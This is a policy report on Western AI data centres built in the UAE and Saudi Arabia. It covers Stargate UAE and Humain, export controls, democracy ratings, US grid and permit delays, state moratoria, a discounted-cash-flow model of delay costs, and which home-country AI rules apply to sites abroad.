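# Geopolitical risks of building Western AI data centres in non-democratic countries

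## What an AI data centre contains, and where Western companies are building abroad

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialised chips that companies use to make and run artificial intelligence models, along with the power lines, cooling equipment and network cables the chips need. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Since 2025, American AI and cloud companies have agreed to put several gigawatts of new capacity in countries whose people cannot vote their rulers out, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Supporters say these projects offer energy, capital and a bigger market for American technology. Critics worry that a foreign government could get hold of valuable models and chips and, since Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, that missiles could destroy them.

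Stargate UAE is the best-known case. Six companies announced it in May 2025: the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, cloud provider Oracle, chip designer Nvidia, Japanese investor SoftBank and network supplier Cisco. Under the plan in SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The cluster will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. It is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which was originally planned to cover ten square miles of Abu Dhabi.

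### Chips, electricity and models

Developers describe the size of a data centre in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the power connection limits how many chips the site can run. The connection also stays the same, while chips change every year or so. The processing capacity of the chips is called compute.

A recent Saudi plan shows roughly how much power AI chips need. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, intends to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips on up to 84 megawatts (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). That is about 3 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, or as much as an electric kettle uses, but continuously. At the same rate, 200 megawatts would power some 65,000 chips and 1 gigawatt more than 300,000. The real numbers will vary with the chip model and cooling, but the order of magnitude is probably right. A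 frontier AI data centre, meaning one with enough advanced chips to train or run the most capable models, often needs hundreds of megawatts.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total power draw divided by the power that reaches its computers. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) gives averages of about 1.8 for the Gulf and 1.54 worldwide, citing the Uptime Institute, an industry body. At 1.8, a site that supplies its computers with 200 megawatts draws 360 in total. The Gulf average includes many older buildings, and Alexander notes that liquid cooling or underground construction can lower the ratio. A headline figure in megawatts is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether it counts the site's total draw or only the power that reaches the computers.

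The partners intend to power the Abu Dhabi campus with nuclear, solar and gas. At full capacity, the campus would consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country's only nuclear plant, Barakah, has a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts, only slightly more than the campus would have.

The chips train and run AI models. For practical purposes, a model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers. During training, a program passes huge amounts of text and other material through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Tens of thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months and must exchange results constantly, so companies prefer to keep them at one site or a few closely linked sites. Using the trained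 model is called inference. The operator loads the finished weights into the chips' memory, and the chips compute an answer to each user's request piece by piece. One request occupies only a small group of chips, so a company can spread inference over many sites.

Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

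The partners have presented Stargate UAE mainly as a site for inference. Their announcement refers to low-latency service, meaning short delays, and the US government describes the campus as a base for serving people within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half of humanity. Light in a glass fibre takes about 16 milliseconds to travel that distance. Shorter delays matter for live speech but much less for a long written answer, which takes the model several seconds to produce.

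Inference requires the complete model weights on site, just as training does, so restricting a data centre to "inference only" is not a security measure. The same Nvidia chips can do either job, and training now often includes inference, because companies train models partly by having them attempt problems many thousands of times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. A site's sensitivity depends on which workloads (training, internal research, serving customers) the operator runs there and which models it loads.

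### Owner, operator, user and host state

OpenAI is one of two companies that run Stargate UAE from day to day, though people often call it OpenAI's data centre. G42 is building it through its subsidiary Khazna, which runs most of the data centres in the UAE. In the launch announcement, the partners did not say who would own the chips, which are a large part of the cost of any such site. The building, the chips and the model weights at a data centre can each belong to a different company.

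The two governments have reserved the campus's compute for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other cloud providers they approve, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, promised that Stargate UAE would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models. Both statements can be true if American companies hold the compute and Emirati ministries buy access from them like any other customer. It is still unclear how the capacity will be divided between Emirati customers and everyone else.

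The host state, the country where the site stands, controls the police, the courts, the airspace and, in the Gulf, usually the electricity company. In Abu Dhabi it also has very close ties to the builder. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An American company in a dispute with its landlord there would be in dispute with a member of the ruling family.

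Other arrangements divide these roles differently. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, runs its own data centres in the Gulf and opened the region's first hyperscale site in Bahrain in 2019. Humain, by contrast, plans to buy chips in its own name, so the owner and the host state are practically the same, and an American company may be only a supplier or tenant. The risks of theft, diversion and pressure depend on who fills each role at least as much as on capacity in megawatts.

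### How democracy indices class the hosts

Two indices are the usual references. Freedom House, a research organisation in Washington, gives countries up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Its *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the UAE 5 and 13, a total of 18 out of 100, and labels it "Not Free". The country bans political parties, holds only limited elections for an advisory body, and leaves final executive, legislative and judicial authority with seven hereditary rulers. It scores zero out of four for both judicial independence and government openness, and these two scores matter more to a data centre than the total. A foreign company that relies on a contract with the state, or with a firm close to it, has little reason to expect a local court to enforce that contract against the rulers. Freedom House has also rated Saudi Arabia "Not Free" for years.

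The other index comes from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for national office. Electoral autocracies hold them, but without the freedoms that would make them fair. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have effective courts, legislatures and civil rights that check the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes Saudi Arabia as a closed autocracy with one of the lowest scores in the world, and counts the Gulf monarchies in general among the most autocratic states.

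Outside the Gulf, countries are harder to classify. Malaysia, whose southern state of Johor has attracted a cluster of foreign data centres, holds competitive elections that governments sometimes lose, and Freedom House has in recent years rated it "Partly Free". It is better treated as a hybrid than grouped with Saudi Arabia. V-Dem counts India as an electoral autocracy, along with Thailand and Kazakhstan, while Freedom House has rated it "Partly Free". A company that promised to stay out of every autocracy on V-Dem's list would have to stay out of India, which few people in Washington who object to the Gulf projects intend.

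The classifications also carry some error. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but they mark 8 of the autocracies and 13 of the democracies as so close to the dividing line that they may belong on the other side. The United States, the companies' home country, dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, for the first time in over fifty years, though it is still two categories above Saudi Arabia.

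This report calls a country non-democratic if an established index classes it as an autocracy or as not free. The UAE and Saudi Arabia clearly qualify. For borderline countries, a more useful test is whether anything inside the country could stop its government from seizing, searching or switching off a foreign data centre.

### Three things people call relocation

Politicians and journalists often describe all of this building as relocation, but the word covers three different events. A company may drop a project planned at home and build it abroad, which moves capacity. It may build abroad in addition to everything it builds at home, which adds capacity. Or a company from the host state may buy Western chips for its own site, which sends Western technology abroad without moving a Western data centre.

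Stargate UAE counts as added capacity, at least as OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes it. The deal paired the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, so both countries were to gain capacity. Humain's purchases are host-owned capacity. Moved capacity is the hardest of the three to document, because this requires showing that a particular American site would have gone ahead if the foreign one had not been available.

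Whether a foreign data centre adds to total computing capacity or displaces a domestic one depends on what is scarce. If chips are the bottleneck and Nvidia can sell every one it makes, a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that does not go to Texas, so the foreign site displaces a domestic one even if nobody cancels a project. If chips are plentiful and American sites are waiting for electricity, the foreign site is a net gain, because its chips would otherwise have sat in a warehouse. Companies that want to build in the Gulf stress the shortage of power, while opponents stress the shortage of chips. Both can be right at different times, since the bottleneck can change from year to year.

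Whether a foreign site replaces a domestic one or adds to it also matters for policy. In November 2026 President Donald Trump warned American companies against building abroad, and MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treats the threat as a new risk for the region's projects. A tax on building abroad could bring back a site that a company had moved overseas. If the site was an addition, the tax might only leave the company with less capacity.

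### The May 2025 agreements and the chips they depend on

Most of the current projects stem from Trump's trip to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025. On 15 May, in Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus under a new framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised to prevent diversion, which means passing controlled chips, or the use of them, to a barred country or company. The two governments also agreed to work together on know-your-customer checks, similar to those banks run on account holders, for anyone seeking access to the compute. According to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips and other advanced technology.

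The Saudi deals relied more on companies than the deal for the Abu Dhabi campus, for which the two governments had said publicly whom the compute was for. The main Saudi buyer was Humain, a subsidiary of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The kingdom launched it that same month and set a target of 6.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a decade. Nvidia agreed to supply a first batch of 18,000 advanced chips. Humain then signed partnerships with a series of American firms, some of which are contributing money as well as equipment.

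None of these agreements was enough to allow chip shipments, because of export controls, the government rules on which chips may go to which countries and buyers. A seller generally needs a licence from the US Commerce Department before shipping the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf. This gives Washington a say over data centres abroad, and it can tighten or loosen the rules without renegotiating any treaty. President Joe Biden's administration wrote a strict worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration reversed that policy in May 2025. *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025), which argues for building in the Gulf and was funded by the General Catalyst Institute, describes the change as a turn from containing the technology to spreading it. That November, the Commerce Department gave the first large approval, authorising exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to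 both G42 and Humain. Washington relaxed the restrictions on the UAE further in July 2026. Some members of Congress now want tighter controls and are trying to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defence act.

Announced plans can far exceed what has been licensed. At about 3 kilowatts each, the 35,000 approved chips would draw roughly 110 megawatts, around half the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE. On the day of that approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which would need close to 2 gigawatts.

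### What companies have announced and what they have built

A data-centre project goes through announcement, financing, chip licensing, construction and commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment before customers depend on it. Companies publicise the first stage most heavily. The table lists the main Gulf projects as of early December 2026.

| Project | Announced size | Builder or owner | Operator | Intended users | Status |
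|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | G42, through Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle | Customers of US cloud and AI companies, including Emirati agencies and firms | Buildings for the first 200 MW complete; commissioning has begun |
| Microsoft with G42 | 200 MW | Khazna | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers | Announced in November 2025, with first capacity due by the end of 2026 |
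| Humain's own sites | Part of a Saudi target of 6.6 GW | Humain | Humain | Saudi state and companies; foreign tenants | Financing for a first 250 MW; Nvidia programme of up to 84 MW due to start in late 2026 |
| AWS with Humain | $5 billion | AWS and Humain | AWS | Cloud customers in Saudi Arabia and beyond | Announced |
| xAI with Humain | 500 MW | Humain and xAI | Unclear | xAI | Announced in November 2025 |

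Stargate UAE is the furthest along. In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings meant to hold the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The same article reports the coming delivery of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman. The Stargate buildings are only now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The partners had promised to have 200 megawatts operating during 2026, so they will either narrowly meet or narrowly miss that deadline. The 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4 per cent of the whole campus's.

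The other 96 per cent is much less certain. Reuters reported in September that, after the Iranian strikes, Emirati officials were considering spreading the later phases over several sites. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, before Stargate, and the 200 megawatts in the table extend a cloud business it already ran in the UAE. AWS also had data centres running in the region well before the 2025 announcements, and the March attacks damaged three of them. These are mostly ordinary cloud sites that host company databases and websites. Experience with them is weak evidence about sites that would hold the weights of a frontier model, but it is what people have in mind when they say that American technology companies already operate in the Gulf without trouble.

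The Saudi programme is the hardest to measure. Besides the projects in the table, Alexander lists an agreement between Humain and the American firms AMD and Cisco for 1 gigawatt by 2030, a joint venture with Saudi Telecom for up to 1 gigawatt more, and a $3 billion deal with the data-centre company AirTrunk. Adding these up would probably count some buildings twice, since a financing round, a chip order and a tenancy can all refer to one site. The plan with Nvidia is the most specific. It includes a number of chips, with large-scale deployment due to begin in mid-2027, and amounts to little more than 1 per cent of the 6.6-gigawatt target.

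The whole Gulf had about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity at the end of 2024, counting sites still under construction, and most of it did conventional cloud work. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each held about 40 per cent of that capacity. Their two headline plans add up to 11.6 gigawatts. Alexander cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the entire United States had around 15 gigawatts of AI compute at the start of 2026. If both plans were completed on schedule, the Gulf would hold a significant part of the world's AI capacity, though American capacity is also growing quickly and the Saudi target is about a decade away.

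MEED, a business publication that follows construction in the Middle East, values the regional pipeline of data-centre projects at $153 billion. That would buy about 5 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity, depending on the cost per gigawatt. Alexander puts that cost at $10 billion to $20 billion or more, while for Stargate UAE it is to be $30 billion. Part of the gap may come from whether an estimate includes the chips. Much of the pipeline will depend on licences, financing and how safe investors think the Gulf is.

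## Why companies look abroad: power, permits and public opposition

To build a large AI data centre at home, an American company needs a grid connection, scarce electrical equipment, permits and a community that will accept the site. Any of these can delay a project by months or years, and in 2026 New York and Texas also paused approvals for large projects. Supporters of building in the Gulf often cite these delays, so their case depends on how long the delays are and whether building there avoids them.

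### The wait for a grid connection

A developer first applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether nearby power plants and lines can handle the extra load. Applicants wait in a queue, and the utility often requires upgrades before it connects the site. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, puts the wait at one to three years for the United States as a whole, three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia, where data centres are most concentrated. Some allied countries are slower than the United States as a whole, with waits of up to seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands.

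New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. In the US, this took an average of five years in 2023, compared with less than two years in the early 2000s. According to Brookings' *The future of data centers* (2025), a power line between regions can take up to ten years to build. A developer can build the data centre itself in about two years, so the electricity often arrives last.

Grid connection queues overstate how much developers will build. Texas faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests in August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about thirty times the AI computing capacity of the United States at the start of the year, and nobody expects developers to build it all. Some file speculative or duplicate requests, and industry insiders say that two-thirds of requests are withdrawn once a utility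 asks for money. Speculative requests still slow real projects because engineers have to study both.

The International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20 per cent of planned data-centre projects, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Delays on that scale would be a serious problem for the industry, but the estimate also suggests that most projects will get their power roughly on time.

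### Transformers, turbines and workers

Even a utility that wants to move quickly may lack the equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and the customer, now take more than two years to reach North American buyers, and sometimes five, compared with about one before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each one to order, and the only American company making the steel they need cannot supply the whole market. Imports met 71 per cent of US demand for large transformers in 2023, according to AGSI, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait.

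Gas turbines are scarce as well. Large ones take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Tariffs have raised the price of copper, steel and aluminium. Brookings also reports shortages of electricians, construction workers and the inspectors who must certify finished buildings.

Moving to the Gulf would avoid some of these problems, such as American tariffs and restrictions on foreign equipment, but not the turbine shortage, because an Emirati utility has to order from many of the same manufacturers.

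### Permits

A large site usually needs environmental and building permits, and rights of way for its power lines and pipes. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described two setbacks in late 2024. Regulators rejected Amazon's plan to expand a data centre with power from a neighbouring nuclear plant, and Meta reportedly gave up on a site after a rare bee species was found nearby.

Other permits are granted very quickly. Crusoe, which runs OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, applied on 11 January 2025 to install ten gas turbines, and the state environmental regulator approved them eleven days later. One industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that specialised firms often obtain permits for several sites at once and then sell the successful ones to technology companies. The operator said electricity was a bigger obstacle than permits. How long a permit takes depends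 heavily on the state, and companies can choose which state to build in.

### Opposition in polls and at the ballot box

Public opinion has become a bigger obstacle than it was when companies signed the first Gulf deals. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey from 2 to 18 March 2026 in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who strongly opposed it. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant. The sample was 1,000 randomly selected adults, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026). In a follow-up web survey in April, half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, particularly water and energy. Others worried about pollution, traffic and higher utility bills. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs.

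The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question twice. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent between 16 June and 19 July, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The later survey covered 1,320 adult citizens and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, and people under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70 per cent. Views of AI in general barely changed between the two surveys. Heavy AI users were nearly as likely to oppose a local data centre as people who never used AI.

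Gallup's figure for March is far higher than Annenberg's for the same period, probably because a quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed construction, while nearly everyone in Gallup's survey took a side. The rise within Annenberg's series is therefore better evidence that opinion has changed than a comparison between the two polls.

Voters also favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled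 votes for December.

The 40 out of 41 result came from places that were not typical. Communities usually hold such a vote because a developer has proposed a data centre or they fear that one will, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Some measures were also non-binding. A town's ban removes one possible site, and the developer can often find another a few counties away.

### State moratoria after the November elections

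A statewide pause is harder to avoid. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill to freeze permits for twelve months, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium by executive order, the first in any state. The order stops new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. At the time, more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in New York, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

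In early December a bill with stricter rules than the order was on its way to Hochul, and some lawmakers argued that the moratorium was too weak (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Texas matters more to the industry because companies have treated it as one of the easiest places to build. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's grid and halted approvals until the audit was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order put about 300 large projects at risk of delay but did not cover many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). In September Abbott told the environmental regulator to pause all data-centre permits (Hawkins, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*).

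By 18 November, about two months later, the regulator was reviewing permits again (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The grid operator had aimed to finish its audit by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

Elsewhere, most restrictions are still local. Larimer County in Colorado, for example, adopted a temporary moratorium. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centres. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on sites above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April after legislators refused to exempt one redevelopment project. Maine did abolish its tax incentives for data centres.

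The November elections may give these bills a better chance. Democrats will control at least 50 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers, including the Texas House, which they took from the Republicans. In July, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that AI advocates feared New York's pause would embolden Democrats elsewhere. But party does not reliably predict positions on data centres. Abbott is a Republican, and so are many of the voters who do not want a data centre nearby.

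### A financial model of delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to estimate what such delays cost. They want democracies to form a coalition to build computing capacity, so they have a stake in the question, but they set out their assumptions in detail. They model an imaginary new 100-megawatt data centre that a large cloud company fills with Nvidia GB200 chips and pays for out of its own cash. They place this site in turn in ten countries (Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States), but not in Saudi Arabia.

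One estimate of a data centre's costs and revenue puts chips and other computing equipment at 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of building. This equipment costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. The estimate assumes that a chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 per cent of the time, so it earns about $5,100 a month. A full site would earn nearly $200 million a month, which implies roughly 39,000 chips. The estimate also assumes that rents fall as newer chips appear and that the owner replaces the equipment every four years.

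From the revenue they subtract electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. This gives a cash flow for each of the site's twelve years of operation. To these they add a terminal value, T, for what the business is still worth at the end, which they set at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Finally, they discount everything at 6 per cent a year above inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less today. In simplified form, with C for each year's cash flow and n for the last year of operation:

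Value = C₁/1.06 + C₂/1.06² + … + Cₙ/1.06ⁿ + T/1.06ⁿ

For the United States this comes to roughly $10 billion. The table lists how much different setbacks would take away from it.

| Change to a 100 MW site in the US | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
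| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The cost of a one-year delay follows almost directly from the 6 per cent discount rate. If the entire $10 billion arrives a year later, its value is divided by 1.06. That is a loss of about $570 million, close to the model's estimate. A company that demanded a higher return would lose a larger share of the site's value. The dollar figures are therefore only as reliable as the discount rate and the estimate of total value, and that estimate depends on guesses about chip rents a decade from now. Because the model discounts by whole years, a six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay.

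The cost to an AI company is probably higher than $543 million. That figure does not include the delay in training its next model if its chips arrive a year late, or the customers it may lose to a rival.

Electricity costs little compared with the revenue a data centre can earn. At an assumed US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 megawatts all year costs about $66 million, while the site's revenue in its first full year could exceed $2 billion. Cheap energy is therefore a weak reason to move a data centre to the Gulf, but getting power sooner could be a good one.

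### How the UAE and the United States compare

The model's results depend most on time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. The estimates are about 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. The UAE ranks first in overall value, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States in second place. These results are for peacetime, and the paper treats the war with Iran separately.

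The UAE's 3.5 per cent advantage is worth about $350 million on a $10 billion site. A two-month head start would account for only about $90 million of that at the model's average rate, so other inputs, such as taxes, probably explain much of the rest. The advantage is also small compared with the uncertainty about demand. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would increase the value of the American site by about 8.5 per cent, more than twice what the company would gain by moving to the UAE.

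The stated confidence is moderate to high for the American figure and lower for the others. The estimate for the UAE relies largely on forecasts for a single project, Stargate UAE. Those forecasts look reasonable so far, since the first 200 megawatts entered commissioning about 19 months after the announcement.

A more serious limitation is that the model's timeline starts only after a project has its main permits and a plan for its power. This leaves out most of the time a company spends finding a site and winning over local authorities, the stage that public opposition prolongs. The real gap between the two countries may therefore be wider than two months, at least where residents object.

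### What a one-year moratorium costs

If the moratorium delays the planned 100-megawatt New York site by exactly a year, the site's value falls by $543 million, from about $10 billion to $9.46 billion, or roughly $45 million per month. The same site in the UAE would be worth about $10.35 billion, so the delay widens the gap between the two from $350 million to about $890 million, before any US tax on foreign sites. For a 1-gigawatt campus, the delay would cost around $5.4 billion, because most costs and revenues grow in proportion to size.

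If every American project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada are secure democracies, so a company seeking to avoid American delays could build there instead of in the Gulf.

A moratorium in one state has a much smaller effect. The company in the example could build in another state and would lose only the time and money it had spent in New York and on finding a new site. The fall to fifth place would require something close to a national moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it unlikely to take effect.

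### Why the UAE can build quickly

The Emirati government owns the utilities and can tell them to put AI projects first. In the United States, a new power line or substation may involve several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments, any of which can slow it down. The UAE also has no equivalent of the Ohio referendums. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, told Transformer in 2024 that Gulf states have experience building power plants quickly. Their governments also have money to invest.

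Speed has its own risks. If planners connect a huge new customer before they have reinforced the grid, outages become more likely.

The UAE does not seem to have much of a cost advantage. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compares a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States and finds similar total costs. The United States has cheaper energy, a milder climate and a more experienced industry. Its main disadvantages are higher building costs and slow permits. The study describes its estimates as provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the UAE. It also leaves out differences in how long it takes to connect very large sites to the grid, so the UAE could still have an advantage in speed.

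The fastest American projects have come online faster than the Emirati average. The first phase of Stargate Abilene in Texas, with 147 megawatts, was running after 13 or 16 months, depending on the estimate. In Indiana, Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts online within 18 months. Both states had accommodating regulators and utilities, which suggests that policy causes much of the delay elsewhere in the country.

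### What on-site gas changes

Many developers now install gas turbines or engines on site to power a data centre until the utility connects it to the grid, an arrangement known as behind-the-meter power. The site in Abilene used gas turbines for part of its first phase, and xAI installed about 460 megawatts of them for its Colossus data centre in Tennessee. Developers expect to use on-site power at about 30 per cent of planned American data centres, according to the research firm Cleanview.

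Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes 18 months to start operating if it has its own gas power and 30 months if it waits for the grid. Their figure of 24 months is the average of the two. By their numbers, a year saved is worth more than $500 million, so a company can pay much more for electricity and still gain overall. For a site of a few hundred megawatts, on-site gas removes much of the reason to build abroad.

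On-site gas generation works less well for the largest campuses. Few contractors have experience running several gigawatts off the grid, and a site without grid backup needs spare turbines or batteries. The turbine shortage also limits how many companies can do this at once. Most operators therefore see on-site gas as a temporary source of power until they can connect to the grid.

On-site gas also doesn't get around a moratorium. New York's limit applies to how much electricity a data centre needs. In Texas, Abbott told the agency that had approved Abilene's turbines in eleven days to stop issuing permits. Burning gas next to a town can also increase opposition, since people already complain about air pollution and noise.

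### How much capacity has opposition pushed abroad?

There is little evidence that local opposition has moved much capacity to the Gulf so far. AGSI describes American companies as "exploring" building there and expects growing resistance at home to push them further in that direction. GovAI suggests that companies may want Emirati sites as a hedge against American delays, but it also lists subsidies and new business opportunities as possible motives. Neither identifies a project that a company cancelled in America because of local opposition and then built in the Gulf.

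The timing also makes it hard to attribute the early deals to the recent backlash. Microsoft's investment in G42 and the launch of Stargate UAE both came more than a year before New York's moratorium. Communities were already fighting individual data centres, but no state had imposed a moratorium. The shortage of power is a more plausible cause, since people were already warning of it. In 2024 the Institute for Progress expected AI data centres worldwide to need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generation would grow by only about 30 gigawatts. Companies could still choose American sites, however. According to Transformer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed building in the UAE but turned to sites in America after officials in Washington objected.

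The capacity involved is also small. The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing capacity in 2025. The 200 megawatts now in commissioning in Abu Dhabi are a little over 1 per cent of the roughly 15 gigawatts the United States had at the start of 2026. Even if OpenAI and its partners had built all of it there only because they could not build it at home, the effect on the American total would be minor. The full campus would have a much larger effect.

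This could change, because data centres take years to plan. A company that lost a site in Ohio or New York in 2026 might not open a replacement abroad until 2028 or later, and it would have no reason to say publicly why it had moved. Texas is probably the state to watch, because the estimate of 24 months for the United States assumes a favourable state like Texas. Abbott's permit pause was short enough that most developers could wait for it to end. If Texas and a few similar states imposed moratoria of a year or more, companies would have far fewer places to build at home.

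## Which domestic rules a move abroad escapes

A company that builds a data centre abroad escapes its home country's rules on land and electricity, but mostly not its rules on AI itself. Legislators have usually tied those to the company that develops a model, the chips it uses or the market where it sells. Copyright is the main exception, because a claim can depend on where the model was trained.

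International law gives a government two main grounds for regulating a data centre. Under the territorial principle, it may regulate activity that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its citizens and companies wherever they act. Several governments can therefore have a claim to regulate the same site, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, but a claim gives control only if the government can enforce it.

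| What the rule attaches to | Example | Does a foreign site escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | New York's moratorium on large data centres | Yes, but the host's own rules apply |
| The company | California's frontier AI safety law | No, unless the company itself moves |
| The chip | US export controls | No, they apply mainly abroad |
| The market | The EU AI Act | No, if the company sells in the EU |
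| The place of training | British copyright law | Often |

### Land and power

New York's moratorium does not apply in Abu Dhabi, and an electricity tax covers only power used in the country that levies it. But host countries have their own rules, which can be strict. Google, which plans to invest €13 billion in data centres in Finland, was told in October 2026 to stop work there because it had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was over (Hong, *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*, 2026). A similar halt is less likely in the UAE because the government has close ties to the main builder.

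### The company and the chip

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Operations count toward the threshold wherever the chips are, so a developer cannot avoid the law by training in Abu Dhabi.

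The Federal Trade Commission can likewise enforce consumer protection law against a company that deceives American customers, even if the servers it uses are in the Gulf. Government testers can get access to a model over a network before its release, so the chips do not have to be in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give US government testers early access to new models.

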